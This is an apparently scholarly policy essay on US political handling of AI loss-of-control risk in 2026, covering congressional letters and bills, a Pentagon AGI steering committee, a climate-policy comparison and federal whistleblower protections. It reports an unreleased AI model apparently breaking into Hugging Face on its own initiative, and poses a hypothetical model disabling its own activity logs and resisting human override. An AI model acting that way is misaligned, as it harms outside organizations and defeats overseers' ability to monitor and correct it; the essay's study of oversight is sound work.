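Jim Banks, a senator from Indiana, made the fullest Republican statement of the problem in May, before the September quarrel. In a letter to five senior officials, including Bessent, Lutnick and Marco Rubio, he commended their work on Mythos and insisted that America must be first to build AI that outperforms people at AI research. He then wrote that there were "unresolved questions" about whether people could keep powerful AI systems under control, and asked what expertise the government needed to test for "loss of control to AI systems themselves" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight*, 2026).

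He also asked what the government would do if a company refused to share information under a voluntary agreement. That went beyond what Trump ordered a few weeks later.

Banks supported the June order on cybersecurity. Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reports that he also urged the administration to have agencies test for the risk of AI that improves itself without human intervention.

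In August, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Bessent about an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face. According to the letter (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026), OpenAI had not released the model, which had apparently decided without human direction that breaking in was the best way to finish its task. OpenAI did not learn that its agent was responsible until several days after Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. Anthropic had separately disclosed that its models had inadvertently entered the systems of three outside organizations. Banks concluded that testing models before release is not enough, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still using it privately. He asked what the government should prepare for if the next generation of systems tried to "escape containment".

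He supported this with a report from the America First Policy Institute, the pro-Trump think tank that had criticised Anthropic in the contract dispute. He asked how well companies protected unreleased models from Chinese theft and rejected arms control agreements with China. Neither the May letter nor the August one mentions effective altruism or contains a prediction of extinction.

Banks's letters are the best evidence that a Republican could raise loss of control in 2026 without sounding like a Democrat. But someone who presents AI control as part of a race with China, as Banks does, has accepted the race and will find it difficult to recommend slowing down if the tests go badly. An official who only wants the tests to happen doesn't have to decide beforehand whether bad results would justify slowing down.

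### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Besides writing letters, Hawley introduced a bill on AI testing in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), the bill would require the Energy Department to run a testing programme for advanced AI and judge how likely a model was to cause serious harm, including through loss of control. Developers would have to take part, whereas Trump's June 2026 order left the choice to them and did not mention loss of control.

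The day after the "hoax" posts, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. In a letter obtained by Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), they argued that recent hacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about what agents could do. They wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". Hawley avoided a fight with Trump, telling reporters that he was glad the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "to put a little more process around it".

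They did not get their vote before the election. Johnson sent the House home until after polling day, and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, preferred a narrower bill he was writing with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. In 2024 Cruz had investigated the people who helped carry out Biden's testing rules, but two years later he was negotiating this bill too. That supports the view that Republicans had objected more to Biden's authorship of the rules than to testing itself, although AI had also become more dangerous by then.

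By the end of September those talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he was "frustrated" and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. One obstacle was the old dispute over states' powers. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate negotiators' draft would let the government block dangerous models but would also override state AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding those laws if the federal standard was weak.

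The midterms improved the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's prospects in Congress, but Trump could still veto it. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). If the bill has not become law by then, it will expire, and Hawley and Blumenthal would have to reintroduce it, this time with Blumenthal's party in charge of the agenda. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require many Republican votes.

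A Democratic Congress could also make AI safety more partisan. If Democrats pass an AI safety bill and Trump vetoes it, Republican voters and officials will have a clearer signal than Biden's order that AI safety is a Democratic issue.

### Whether voters divide as their leaders do

Voters are much less divided over AI by party than members of Congress are. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. About half of Republicans and about half of Democrats chose "more concerned than excited". Mathur wrote a year later that voters of both parties mostly opposed data centers near their homes, while their representatives disagreed about AI along party lines.

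Those questions are about daily life and local construction, and someone can dislike both without expecting a catastrophe. In the September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. If Republicans and people who lean towards them make up 45% of adults, then at least about 18% of that group must have seen the risk, because all other adults together could account for only 55 of the 63 points. If a more plausible 70% of other adults saw it, then so did about 54% of Republicans.

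Many Republican voters probably fear AI catastrophe, which Trump calls a hoax. Zaller would expect the most attentive of them to move towards Trump's position as he repeats it, unless Republicans such as Hawley and Kennedy keep contradicting him.

### The steering committee on advanced AI

Congress has also required the Pentagon by law to think about AGI. In July 2025 Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Although Rounds had hosted one of the fellows whose funding Politico questioned in 2023, Congress put a version of his proposal into the annual defense authorization act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The act changed the name to the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" but kept AGI among the committee's duties.

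The full provision is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Congress told the defense secretary to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the members include the second-ranking officers of the military services. They must:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", and for reducing its risks
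- forecast which models and technologies could lead to AGI
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and plan defences against it
- study how advanced AI would affect commanders, including "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence"
- propose guardrails that keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical"

The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the report. The provision lapses at the end of 2027. Congress did not define AGI, as Lawfare points out, so the committee's members may first disagree about what they are supposed to study.

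It is unclear whether the committee has met. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had created it, and none seems to have appeared since. The department doesn't have to announce the committee's meetings, so the lack of public evidence proves little. Congress gave the committee no staff or money of its own. Basumallik and colleagues warn that busy leaders may delegate the work to subordinates who write a report that satisfies Congress but avoids the difficult questions.

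The Pentagon's record on a related office is discouraging. It chose the office in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI, and by February 2026 it had filled three of the office's ten authorized posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

Banks tried to keep the new committee on Hegseth's agenda. In a letter on 3 March, the same week Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Banks asked him for a staff briefing within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He suggested that the committee study whether AI could rapidly improve itself and whether China was pursuing this. His suggestions did not cover the possibility of an American system escaping American control, which he raised in his May letter.

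### Raising AGI as an assigned task

The provision can help an officer even if the committee does little. Suppose the Army's vice chief of staff, who sits on the committee by law, needs a paper on whether commanders could override an advanced AI system, and his staff assigns it to a colonel. An honest answer has to cover a system that resists being overridden, so the colonel must write about loss of control. Nobody can reasonably treat the subject as evidence of the colonel's politics, because Congress chose it and Trump signed the provision into law.

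An officer who hasn't been asked is in a weaker position but can still use the text. A major at a war college could present a study of shutdown failures as a contribution to the report due in January, quoting the phrase about human override. To stop the study, a superior would then have to turn down work on a legal requirement. The major would also have a reason to use the term AGI, which the administration mostly avoids in its other documents.

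Officials are much better protected in studying the subject than in what they conclude about it. General Kruse's agency was also doing assigned work when it contradicted Trump on Iran, and if that is why Hegseth removed him, the assignment did not protect him. The colonel's paper would also have to get past Emil Michael, who sits on the committee as under secretary for research and engineering. Michael has described the push for AI safety as the product of a dystopian ideology. He could steer the work towards China's pursuit of AGI, which the provision covers just as explicitly, and limit human override to a paragraph at the end.

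Congress may add more such duties. In October 2026, senators from both parties proposed a bill that would direct the defense secretary to set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). If it passed, someone in the Pentagon would have to read those reports, and an officer with that job could pass on a warning about a model's behaviour as a routine part of the work.

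## Climate change in the Pentagon as an earlier case

Climate change is an earlier case of a threat whose standing in the Pentagon depended on who was president. It became a planning requirement under Obama, lost favor with the White House in Trump's first term, became a priority under Biden, and was a phrase to delete under Hegseth. The record covers ten years, which is long enough to see which work survived when the subject became unwelcome. During that time, an intelligence analyst left government after the White House objected to what he had written.

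### One directive, three presidents

The Pentagon wrote its first climate strategy in 1998 and declared global warming a national security issue about a decade later, according to Floodlight's *Pentagon retreats from climate fight even as heat and storms slam troops*. In January 2016 Robert Work, Obama's deputy defense secretary, signed a directive that assigned duties for dealing with climate change. In *New Department of Defense Directive on Climate Change Adaptation and Resilience*, Titley (2016) called directives an "arcane bureaucratic tool" but an influential one, and thought this one might be the most meaningful climate document the department had released.

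In the Department of Defense's *Climate Change Adaptation and Resilience* (2016), Work told mission planners to identify the effects of climate change, take them into account and manage the risks. Logistics officials had to consider threats to supply routes and stockpiles, regional commanders had to assess risks to American interests in their areas, and personnel officials had to plan for the health of the troops. Work defined climate change as variations in average weather that last for decades and didn't mention what causes them, so an officer could follow all his instructions without taking a position on fossil fuels.

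Work had based the directive on an Obama executive order that Trump revoked in March 2017, but the directive stayed in force. When the Department of Defense amended it in August 2018, officials kept the title and the climate language, changed only the office in charge, and still cited the revoked order.

Many bases had not followed the policy closely. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, visited 45 installations for a December 2017 report and found that only a third had included climate adaptation in their plans (Inside Climate News' *U.S. Military Not Doing Enough to Prepare Bases for Climate Change*). GAO's *Climate Resilience* (June 2019) criticised bases for not using climate projections consistently. Of 23 bases in that review, 15 had considered some climate effects, and the department agreed that it should assess the risks better (ENR's *Military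 Project Designs Lack Best Climate Change Risk Assessment*). So the Pentagon could still accept a recommendation on climate in the middle of Trump's first term.

Biden's defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, gave climate change much higher priority. In 2021 he called it an "existential threat to our nation's security", and his department later requested $5 billion for one year of climate work. Work's directive had been about adapting to a changing climate. The Department of Defense's *Climate Adaptation Plan 2024–2027* (2024) added the aim of reducing greenhouse gas emissions, including through net-zero bases.

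The military has its own reasons to burn less fuel. Sherri Goodman, who led the Pentagon's environmental work under Clinton, wrote that one soldier died for every 24 fuel convoys in Afghanistan. But emissions targets were also Democratic energy policy, which made the rest of the military's climate work easier to attack as partisan. The civil rights agenda in Biden's AI order likewise made the rest of the order easier to attack.

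### Rod Schoonover's testimony

Rod Schoonover, a former chemistry professor, was a senior analyst in the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research. On 5 June 2019 he and two other intelligence officials testified to the House Intelligence Committee about climate change and national security. Trump's director of national intelligence had already named climate change in his annual survey of threats that January, according to Eos' *Trump administration suppressed science, climate analyst charges*.

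*The National Security Implications of Climate Change*, the 12-page statement Schoonover (2019) prepared for the hearing, is mostly cautious. He thought climate change alone was unlikely to make any state collapse in the next few decades. He wrote that most estimates showed limited damage to the world economy over 20 years, and that some populations would benefit. He expected climate change to worsen existing problems, such as disputes over water and fish, migration, and unrest in countries with weak governments. He also listed nine possible tipping points, including rapid melting of polar ice, and warned that scientists knew too little to say when the world might cross one.

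In one much stronger sentence, he wrote that unless something major intervened, he saw "few plausible future scenarios" without significant and "possibly catastrophic" harm. That sentence drew particular attention from the White House, according to *White House blocked intelligence aide's written testimony on climate change* (2019), a Washington Post story carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer.

Three White House offices raised objections. The National Security Council commented on almost every page, and two people familiar with the document attributed the comments to William Happer, a physicist on its staff who rejected the scientific consensus. In comments quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Testimony on climate raises fuss* (2019), Happer called the testimony "climate alarm propaganda" and dismissed "tipping points" as a slogan for "the scientifically illiterate" and a favorite of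 Al Gore's science adviser. In that last remark, he judged a scientific term by its association with a Democrat. Other comments, in the annotated copy of Schoonover's *Statement for the Record* (2019), made checkable claims, such as that the world had warmed faster around the year 1000.

The Office of Legislative Affairs wanted the largest cuts. Its staff proposed deleting five pages that set out the temperature record and explained how heat, drought and floods put societies under strain. A note in the margin gave the reason that these sections did not directly address the hearing's topic. In an email the day before the hearing, Daniel Greenwood of that office objected that the testimony did not reflect "the coordinated IC position, or the administration's position". (IC stands for intelligence community.)

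Greenwood's first point is reasonable, since White Houses routinely check testimony and one analyst should not present his own conclusions as those of every intelligence agency. But an official told the Post more bluntly that the statement did not "jibe" with what the administration was trying to do on climate change. The committee did receive written statements from the other two witnesses. One of these, *Statement for the Record* (Kiemel, 2019), also discussed a changing climate. The White House was apparently willing to let officials discuss the security consequences of climate change, but not to let Schoonover put the science behind them on the record.

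His bureau refused to make the cuts. The White House then let him speak but kept his written statement out of the hearing record. Norman Ornstein of the American Enterprise Institute explained that this mattered because a written statement formally represents a department, while listeners can take spoken remarks as one person's opinion. The decision failed to hide the science. The Post obtained the full text, and six days after the hearing Pingree (2019), in *Dr. Schoonover's Remarks on National Security Implications of Climate Change*, put part of it in the Congressional Record.

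Schoonover resigned on 12 July. There is no report that anyone fired, demoted or threatened him. He told The Nation (*Inside Trump's War on Climate Science*) that intelligence officers have "one job", to provide information, and that he did not think he could be effective after such a public dispute. He had been on good terms with the administration until then. In a newspaper article quoted in KPAX's *Former State Dept analyst says White House is undercutting evidence* (2019), he took pride in "many positive and productive interactions" with senior officials during 30 months under Trump.

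The content of the testimony is the only reason the record supports for what the White House did. Schoonover was afraid people would paint him as "an Obama person", because an Obama speech had drawn him into government, but neither Greenwood's email nor the published comments mention that. Nor did anyone object to a former employer of his. The evidence that officials suppressed a warning because of its content is stronger here than in any of the AI cases. But they acted against his written testimony, not his job. He left because he thought he could no longer do the job properly, though he called leaving "excruciating".

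### What Hegseth banned

In Trump's second term, the Pentagon's own leaders turned against the subject. On 9 March 2025 Hegseth posted that the department "does not do climate change crap", as the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth says Department of Defense will no longer do 'climate change crap'* (2025) reported. Eight days later the Department of Defense (2025) issued his formal memorandum, in which he called climate considerations "unrelated to the Department's mission". He ordered that:

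- every part of the department remove climate change from its mission statements
- the under secretary for acquisition review the department's existing rules and revise them to match
- nobody plan or budget for "climate change initiatives" in the department's multi-year spending programme

He then added an exception. Officials could still assess how weather affected operations, reduce weather-related risks and improve "the resilience of military installations".

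Hegseth didn't define a climate change initiative, so whether a project fell under the exception depended largely on how it was described. Suppose one base commander asks for a sea wall because the base flooded last year, and another asks for the same wall because scientists project higher seas by 2050. The first request is plainly meant to reduce a weather risk, but the second may count as a forbidden initiative. Critics told Scientific American that the exception missed the point.

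Other officials treated climate work as part of a left-wing programme. When Navy Secretary John Phelan ended a Biden-era climate plan, spokesman Sean Parnell, who later defended the department against Anthropic, summed up the policy as "less woke, more warfighting". Another official listed climate "zealotry" among the "woke chimeras of the Left" (Axios, *From subs to bases, "climate change crap" has consequences for U.S. military*, 2025).

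The Pentagon cancelled 91 studies on climate and social science to save $30 million, out of a budget of about $850 billion. Waldman (2025), in *Pentagon starts purging 'climate change crap'*, reported that several had examined whether a hotter planet could cause more instability in Africa. According to Floodlight, the Pentagon also shut a website that supplied climate data for military planning, and the services' climate plans were no longer publicly available. In its 2026 budget request, the Pentagon proposed cutting $1.6 billion of climate spending but did not make clear where most of the cuts would fall.

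### The same work under other names

Congress had already made some of this work compulsory. Since 2020 the law has required bases to consider resilience to natural disasters in their master plans, including future risks and projects to reduce them. The Senate had also asked for an audit of how bases recover from disasters, which GAO finished under Hegseth. GAO's *Military Installations* (2026), published in February, put the damage from extreme weather at more than $15 billion over a decade. Repairing Tyndall Air Force Base after a single hurricane cost about $4.5 billion. All 12 bases that GAO examined had made resilience improvements. A year after Hegseth called climate change a distraction, the department agreed to collect better data on extreme weather and other disasters.

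John Conger, a former senior Pentagon official, wrote in *Managing Disaster at the US Department of Defense* (2026) that the Pentagon had "assiduously avoided" the word "climate" for a year, and that Congress had done the same. At a House hearing in March, members instead discussed natural disasters and resilience, which he called "proxy topics". Sarah Elfreth, a Democrat whose district includes the Naval Academy, asked about flooding and storm drains. Conger recommended that people concerned about climate security take the same approach, at least for 2026.

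Some useful work never depended on the term "climate change". The Army can teach soldiers to treat overheating without explaining why summers are getting hotter. Until about a decade ago, someone died of heat at Fort Benning in Georgia every three years. In 2019, during Trump's first term, the Army opened a Heat Center there, where soldiers learn to cool an overheated fellow soldier with frozen bed sheets.

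Hegseth has also ordered measures that would help in a climate disaster, though he justified them by the danger that an enemy could cut bases off. *What is FORTRESS?* (Cook, 2026) describes Hegseth's plan of 30 September for most bases to run for 90 days without outside supplies, which includes energy independence and stronger installations. The plan need not be read as disguised climate policy, but it would help bases generate their own power after a hurricane as well as after sabotage.

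These substitutes mostly protect the department's own property. They don't cover work like Schoonover's, which was about other countries, because officials can't justify a study of drought and unrest in Africa as an improvement to a base in Florida. Even at home, planners have lost a source of data about the future risks they must consider. The Pentagon kept much of its ability to repair and strengthen buildings but lost some of its ability to anticipate problems. That is discouraging for analysts who worry about AI catastrophe, because anticipating problems is most of what they do.

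### How far the comparison with AI goes

Climate change and AI safety lost favor in a similar way. Officials associated each with a left-wing programme and attacked its vocabulary first, and Trump eventually called both hoaxes. Practical work continued wherever it had a military purpose. The label "resilience" helped climate work continue, and "control and robustness" could do roughly the same for AI safety.

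The evidence that AI could escape human control is very different from the evidence for climate change. Schoonover could print NASA's temperature record back to 1880 and point out that 18 of the last 20 years were the warmest on record. Happer could reject that only by attacking the record itself. An analyst writing about loss of control has laboratory experiments, a few incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, and expert estimates that differ enormously. A sceptical superior can accept every result and still doubt that it applies to the systems the military uses.

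AI evidence also goes out of date within months, so a careful paper can be obsolete before it clears review. But new evidence can change minds just as quickly. The Mythos tests got the Treasury secretary's attention within weeks, while Hegseth still does not allow the word "climate" after $15 billion of storm damage.

An official who warns about AI is in a safer political position than one who warns about climate change. The parties were already divided over climate change when Hegseth took office, and the letter protesting the cancelled studies came from Democrats, according to Reuters' *Democratic lawmakers slam Pentagon for scrapping climate studies* (2025). On AI, Republicans such as Jim Banks and Josh Hawley have also asked about loss of control. The climate case may therefore exaggerate the present risk of raising AI, though it is a fair guide to what could happen if the parties divide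 fully over it.

Renaming the work is more dangerous with AI than with climate change. A stronger roof resists a hurricane whatever caused it. But work labeled cyber defense, such as securing a network against foreign hackers, may not stop a model that the network's owners have installed and given passwords. Some precautions, such as limiting what any one account can do, help against both, but others make sense only to someone who has considered that the model itself might be the adversary.

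Officials who cared about climate change also had time to wait for another president. The 2016 directive outlasted Trump's first term, and the law on base planning has no end date, whereas Congress's committee on advanced AI expires at the end of 2027. A four-year delay in building sea walls is expensive but usually recoverable. If AI keeps improving as fast as it did in 2026, an official who waits for the next president before warning about loss of control may be too late.

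## Job protections and studies of how officials respond to politics

Rod Schoonover chose to leave the State Department in 2019, and the White House would probably have found it hard to fire him over his testimony. Career civil servants who had finished their probation could make the government give a reason for firing them and defend it. Formally, most still could in December 2026. But by then Trump had taken that right away from about 8,000 employees, and the board that hears appeals had lost its independence. Government lawyers were also arguing in court that the president could dismiss many other career officials without giving a reason. These changes made it riskier to annoy a superior on any subject, though they were not about AI.

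### Tenured civil servants

Congress banned political firings in 1883. In 1912 it allowed agencies to dismiss career employees only for a cause connected with the good of the service, and in 1978 it set up the present procedure, as Candela (2026), in *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason*, recounts. An agency that wants to fire a tenured employee must give written notice and consider a reply. The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. (Candela, a former Justice Department lawyer, is contesting her own dismissal there.)

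A manager who dislikes an analyst's paper on loss of control can punish her without firing her. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals against dismissals, demotions and suspensions of more than 14 days, but generally not against a missed promotion or a move to a duller job at the same pay. To challenge those decisions, she has to complain to the Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency that investigates such cases, and show an illegal motive, such as hostility to her political party or retaliation for whistleblowing. Illegal motives are hard to prove because managers usually have several legitimate reasons for choosing one person over another.

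The administration has stopped following the procedure for some career officials. Its lawyers argue that Article II of the Constitution lets the president dismiss "inferior officers" (people below the top rank who exercise significant government authority) despite any protection Congress has given them. In February 2025 the Justice Department fired two immigration judges, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, without giving a reason. Both had permanent posts, according to the MSPB's *Case Report for March 27, 2026* (2026), the appeals board's summary of its decision. But the board accepted the government's argument and ruled that it had no power to hear their case.

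The president can now dismiss the board's members at will, and the administration has removed job protection from the lawyers who draft the board's decisions (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, 2026).

Two district judges have rejected the Article II argument. One ruled for Mary Comans, the former chief financial officer of the federal disaster agency. The other ruled on 26 October that the Justice Department had unlawfully fired Maurene Comey, a prosecutor (Whisnant, 2026, *Obama judge rebukes Trump DOJ over firing of James Comey’s daughter*). Comey says the department fired her because her father, the former FBI director, is a longtime opponent of Trump, or because of the politics it assumed she had. The department has appealed (Lorrain, 2026, *Judge Rules Against Politicalization of DOJ’s Workforce*).

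The law is still changing. Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* that another judge let a fired immigration judge's lawsuit go ahead in early December. A full federal appeals court is due to hear the Jackler case on 10 December. In *Quick Take*, Ricketts (2026), who writes for a group that supports Justice Department employees, expects the rulings there and at the Supreme Court to determine what protection thousands of officials keep.

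An AI analyst should be safe from the Article II argument even if the government wins. Comans supervised about 450 people and managed a budget of roughly $45 billion, and the judge in her case still doubted that she was an officer. Baker and colleagues thought she probably was, but only because regulations let her approve certain disaster costs. Someone who tests how well a model can hack or writes an assessment of China's AI has no such authority. But if an agency claimed otherwise, the analyst might first have to argue this before a board that the president controls.

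Many Defense Department civilians also used to have union contracts that let them contest a punishment. On 9 April 2026, Hegseth told the department's agencies to end nearly all of these contracts, according to a complaint that American Federation of Government Employees Local 1410 (2026) and other unions filed in July.

### Posts moved to Schedule Policy/Career

On 3 June 2026, the day after he signed his order on AI testing, Trump signed an unrelated order that moved about 8,000 career employees into Schedule Policy/Career, a category for posts that influence policy. The White House promises in *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* that agencies will still fill these posts on merit, "not political affiliation". But McKenzie (2026) reports in *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* that employees in these posts can no longer appeal to the Merit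 Systems Protection Board (MSPB) against a suspension, demotion or firing. They also cannot appeal against the move itself, because the board abolished that right in March with its *Appellate Jurisdiction Update*.

*Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) reviews the order's 229-page list of posts. The Defense Department and the Commerce Department, which houses the AI testing office, are among the five departments with the most posts on the list. Officials said 97% of the posts were at or above the highest grade of the general pay scale. Most junior analysts therefore kept their protection, but many of their managers lost it. A junior analyst's warning usually reaches a decision-maker only if a manager passes it on, which is now riskier for managers who lost protection.

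The list may grow, since the administration first estimated that it would move 50,000 people. Bednar suspects that it began with senior staff because moving them is easier to defend in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) notes that the administration has read the category broadly enough to cover people who merely view or circulate unpublished policy proposals, which almost everyone who works on AI policy does.

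The official case for the change is that supervisors find it too hard to remove people who perform badly or "obstruct the democratic process by intentionally subverting Presidential directives" (Office of Personnel Management, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service*). The agency's director, Scott Kupor, told reporters that disagreement would matter only if it led employees to "actively thwart or undermine" the administration's priorities (Federal News Network, *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees*, 2026).

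The distinction is reasonable, since no organization can function if its staff refuse lawful orders. By Kupor's standard, a Pentagon manager could safely write that a new model might evade its operators. A manager who delayed the model until someone had tested for that would be at greater risk, because Hegseth had put speed first in his January memorandum. In either case, the manager's superiors would decide whether the conduct was disagreement or obstruction.

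These employees cannot take a complaint of retaliation to the Special Counsel either. Under OPM's *Policy Template*, they complain to their agency's own lawyers within 15 business days of learning what happened. The lawyers choose someone in their office to decide the case. The agency's head or chief lawyer may reopen the decision, but nobody else reviews it. The template bans the same abuses that the law bans for other employees, including political discrimination. But POGO's *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* argues that such protections are "merely symbolic" without independent enforcement.

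Unions and watchdog groups are challenging the category in court. Bednar thinks they have serious arguments, including that the government took away a legal right without a hearing, but expects the Supreme Court to be harder to persuade than the lower courts.

### New recruits

Civil servants on probation, usually in their first year or two, have the least protection. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) took over their appeals from the Merit Systems Protection Board on 2 September 2026. Under OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals*, only some of them can appeal, they have to prove their case, and they cannot demand the agency's emails as evidence.

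Under the new rule, the right to appeal a dismissal depends on the reason for it. Suppose an agency fires a model tester in her first year. If it fired her for being a Democrat, she can appeal, because the rule covers "partisan political reasons". If it fired her for having worked at Anthropic, that seems to count as a reason from before her appointment. The agency must give her such a reason in writing before firing her and consider her answer, but she can appeal only if it skips those steps. If it fired her for predicting that people will lose control of AI, she cannot appeal to OPM unless she can show that the motive was partisan.

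Trump's posts might help an official appeal if she is fired for worrying about AI. The more clearly the administration treats that worry as a Democratic belief, the easier it is to argue that the firing was partisan. But OPM would decide the appeal, and its director works for the president.

Fired officials who win in court may still not get their jobs back. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that OPM had unlawfully directed agencies to fire thousands of new employees. He did not order their reinstatement, partly because many had moved on, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* (2025). The government appealed and told the appeals court that the workers were "simply out of luck", according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*.

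### Intelligence staff

Intelligence agencies have long had more freedom to dismiss employees than other agencies have. The CIA director can fire any employee whenever he considers it advisable in the interests of the United States, and the defense secretary has a narrower version of the same power over the Pentagon's intelligence staff. Many of these employees cannot appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

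Managers can also end an analyst's career by starting a review that leads to the loss of her security clearance. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the Merit Systems Protection Board may not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. An analyst who believes she lost hers for whistleblowing can complain to an inspector general, and then ask a panel of inspectors general from other agencies to review her case. The panel can only recommend a remedy to the head of her agency.

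Intelligence analysts have one protection that other civil servants lack. A 2004 law requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies, to have someone who can look into complaints that politics has distorted an analysis. An analyst could use this process if her superiors softened her estimate of the risk of losing control of AI, though it protects the estimate more than her job.

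In June 2026, the acting director of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence removed about 50 career and political staff in less than a week, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*. The removals were part of a wider effort to shrink the office, so they are not evidence of how it treats warnings about AI. They do show how little security borrowed staff have. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*, reported that officers on loan from other agencies had apparently gone back to them. An officer who returns to her old agency still has a job, so she would have little to appeal, even if the work she left was important.

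### Military officers

Officers have no right to a particular job, and a superior with the authority to assign them can move them or remove them from command without proving misconduct. An officer with several years' service can usually demand a hearing before the military discharges him, but his superiors rarely need to take that step. Captains and majors passed over twice for promotion normally have to leave the service or retire. A three- or four-star general holds that rank only while in the post, so removal usually means retirement.

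Promotion boards meet in secret and judge officers from a file of past evaluations. If a major's paper on losing control of AI led his commander to write a slightly less favorable evaluation, the major might never learn why the board passed him over, and the board would not know about the paper. The president can also remove an officer from a promotion list after the board has selected him.

An officer who thinks this has happened can ask his service to correct his record. He can also complain to an inspector general under the Military Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers reports to Congress, inspectors general and the chain of command. Courts seldom interfere in promotions. Military law also makes it a crime for an officer to use contemptuous words about the president or the defense secretary, so an officer who rejects the claim that AI risk is a hoax has to word his disagreement carefully.

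### What a whistleblower has to show

Protection for whistleblowers depends on what they disclose. The law covers evidence of a broken law or rule, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Employees can be mistaken and still be protected if, in the words OPM takes from the statute, a "disinterested observer" with the same essential facts could reasonably have reached the same conclusion.

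A forecast of loss of control fits the last category, a substantial and specific danger, best, but not well. The leading case is about Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, who told a newspaper in 2003 that her force was too small to keep people safe. In 2008 a federal appeals court said that judges deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may come, and how serious it would be. It added that a warning about a danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions should not be protected. Chambers, whose warnings included specific claims about traffic accidents on a parkway, eventually won her job back.

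AI catastrophe easily meets the test of seriousness. Likelihood and timing are harder to show because experts' estimates differ so much, and a forecast for 2035 would be weaker than one for next year. The observer in the test must also be able to conclude that the government's actions are evidence of the danger, but a warning about a model that a private company is training may have no connection with anything the government has done.

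Congress also excluded communications about lawful policy decisions from the definition of a disclosure, unless the employee reasonably believes that they reveal one of the listed wrongs. For example, a Commerce Department tester might tell a congressional committee that voluntary testing is too weak and that models may escape human control within five years. Because the president was entitled to choose voluntary testing, a manager could argue that her warning is a policy disagreement, and might well win.

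Suppose the same tester reports that a model her department has installed switched off its own activity logs twice last week, and that her manager refused to disconnect it from a system that handles emergency calls. The law would probably protect her, because she has described a near and specific danger and a government decision that made it worse. She would not need to mention loss of control. The law is much better suited to reports of incidents than to predictions of them, which is a serious weakness when a warning is meant to prevent the first incident.

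The Constitution offers little more protection. In Garcetti v. Ceballos (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, which would include most memos and briefings. An official who writes a newspaper article in her own time has a better claim, but the courts would weigh that claim against her agency's interest in running smoothly.

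In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect people who work at AI companies, but not the Commerce Department's tester. It could still help her, because more insiders might tell the government what their employers' models had done. The bill also uses the phrase "substantial and specific danger", so an engineer who merely predicted a catastrophe could have the same difficulty as an official. Like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it will expire in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

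### Who leaves and who stays quiet

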